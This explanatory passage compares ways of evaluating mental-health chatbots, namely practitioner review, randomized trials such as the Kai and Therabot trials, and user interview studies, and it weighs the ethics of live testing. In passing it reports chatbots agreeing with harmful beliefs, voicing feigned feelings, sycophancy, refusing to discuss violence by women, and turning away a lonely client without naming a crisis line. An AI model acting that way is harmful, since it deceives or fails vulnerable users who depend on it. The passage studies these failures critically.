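Users were much happier with chatbots than the Brown practitioners were. In the Kai trial, 92.4 percent described the conversations as supportive and non-judgmental, and 75.7 percent wanted to keep using Kai afterwards, compared with 58.4 percent who wanted to continue group therapy. Users and practitioners shared some complaints. Wysa's users liked having it available but used it less because they found the conversations limited.

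High satisfaction doesn't prove the practitioners wrong, because a client may feel understood by a chatbot that agrees with a harmful belief, and rate it highly. Users also can't report a missed warning sign if they didn't recognize it themselves. But they are better judges of whether a reply felt cold, which the psychologists could only predict.

The two groups seem to disagree most about warmth between users and chatbots. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author of the Therabot trial, told Dartmouth, "We did not expect that people would almost treat the software like a friend." He took this to mean that users were forming relationships with Therabot. Dartmouth's article describes trust between patient and caregiver as essential to successful therapy. The Brown practitioners listed a similar bond as a violation, "Pseudo-Therapeutic Alliance". Both views could be right, since a bond that keeps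 someone in treatment for eight weeks may become a problem after two years.

It is less clear whether users value the phrases the psychologists called deceptive, such as "I understand". The trials asked people about the whole experience, so a student who calls Kai supportive may be thinking of its exercises. Jacobson guesses that people felt comfortable because a bot won't judge them, and a chatbot can avoid judging people without pretending to have feelings. The pooled analysis also gives reason for doubt, since generative chatbots showed more empathy than older scripted ones, but users didn't form a stronger alliance with them than with other conversational programs. To find out, researchers would have to give some users a chatbot that uses these phrases and others the same chatbot without them.

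Interviews can get closer to what a particular reply meant to someone. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) interviewed 20 British adults who reported a diagnosis such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder and already used LLMs for support. The interviews covered why they had turned to a chatbot, how it fitted into their lives and how it compared with a human counselor. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used LLMs for emotional support at least once a week. For four weeks, eight of them also described each exchange in a diary soon after it happened, and they could attach the transcript.

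A diary entry with its transcript comes closest to what the Brown study lacked, because it shows both what the chatbot wrote and how the user reacted to it. But samples of 20 and 18 are too small to show how common an experience is. Both teams also recruited current users, so anyone whose experience with a chatbot had made them quit for good would not have qualified.

### Does a breach of ethics lead to harm?

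None of these studies shows whether clients do worse after receiving replies that fall short of professional standards. To find out, researchers would need to judge the replies by those standards, then compare clients who received bad ones with clients who didn't. The Therabot team had transcripts and symptom scores, but it corrected only 13 replies, too few for such a comparison.

The wider literature has the same gap. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on how LLM chatbots might harm mental health. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but concluded that nobody yet knows how often problems such as bias and sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

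Some breaches are wrong whatever their effect on symptoms. A chatbot that refuses to discuss violence by women treats some victims unfairly even if they feel no worse a month later. But long replies and a rigid method are a concern mainly because clients might do badly as a result, so the missing evidence about outcomes matters a great deal for those complaints.

### The case for and against live testing

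Each design puts a different risk on the people who take part:

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses | Risk to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner review | Unsafe replies and poor technique, including faults a client might not notice | Symptoms, trust, dependence and dropout | Almost none when researchers replay old messages; some for testers who discuss their own problems |
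| Randomized trial | Average effects on symptoms, dropout and common harms | Rare harms, and what happens without supervision | A bad reply can reach someone in distress; controls may wait for help |
| User study | How a reply felt, and how people use chatbots in daily life | Cause and effect, people who quit, and faults users don't recognize | Little added risk from the chatbot, but some loss of privacy |

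The best argument for live testing is that people already use these chatbots without supervision. In a trial, researchers at least screen participants, get their consent and have staff ready to step in. Trials may also lead to help for people who have none. Jacobson estimates that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. If a chatbot helps, refusing to test it also harms the people it could have helped, though they are harder to identify.

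However, supervision doesn't prevent all harm. Therabot's staff read replies after users had received them, so a cruel reply would have reached the user before anyone could correct it. Someone in a crisis may also be unable to weigh the risks on a consent form. And if researchers have already seen a chatbot turn away a lonely client without naming a crisis line, it would be hard to justify testing it on more lonely clients to measure the harm.

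Careful trials also tend to leave out the people the Brown psychologists worried about most. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders. That was the responsible choice, but Kai's good results don't apply to those students. Rare harms are also hard to rule out. To be reasonably confident that a harm affects fewer than one user in 1,000, researchers would need to expose about 3,000 users to the risk and find no cases.

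Students in the Kai trial's control group, who were on a waiting list, became more anxious over the 12 weeks. They might have done so anyway, but offering controls another form of support would be kinder to them and a stricter test of the chatbot.

These objections are strongest against testing a chatbot on patients without evaluating it first. The Dartmouth team evaluated earlier versions of Therabot and began the trial after more than 90 percent of the replies met good therapeutic practice. A study like Brown's would suit that earlier stage, where psychologists can find the worst replies while nobody is depending on them. A chatbot that passes could go to people with mild symptoms under close supervision, and later to a wider group with less supervision.

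Studying people who already use a chatbot avoids much of the problem, since the researchers don't expose anyone to it. But the researchers may read a transcript in which someone plans to end their life, and they can't simply record it as data. Heinz told Dartmouth that a study team has to be able to intervene, "possibly right away". Once the team intervenes, it is no longer observing what happens when a person in crisis has only the chatbot.
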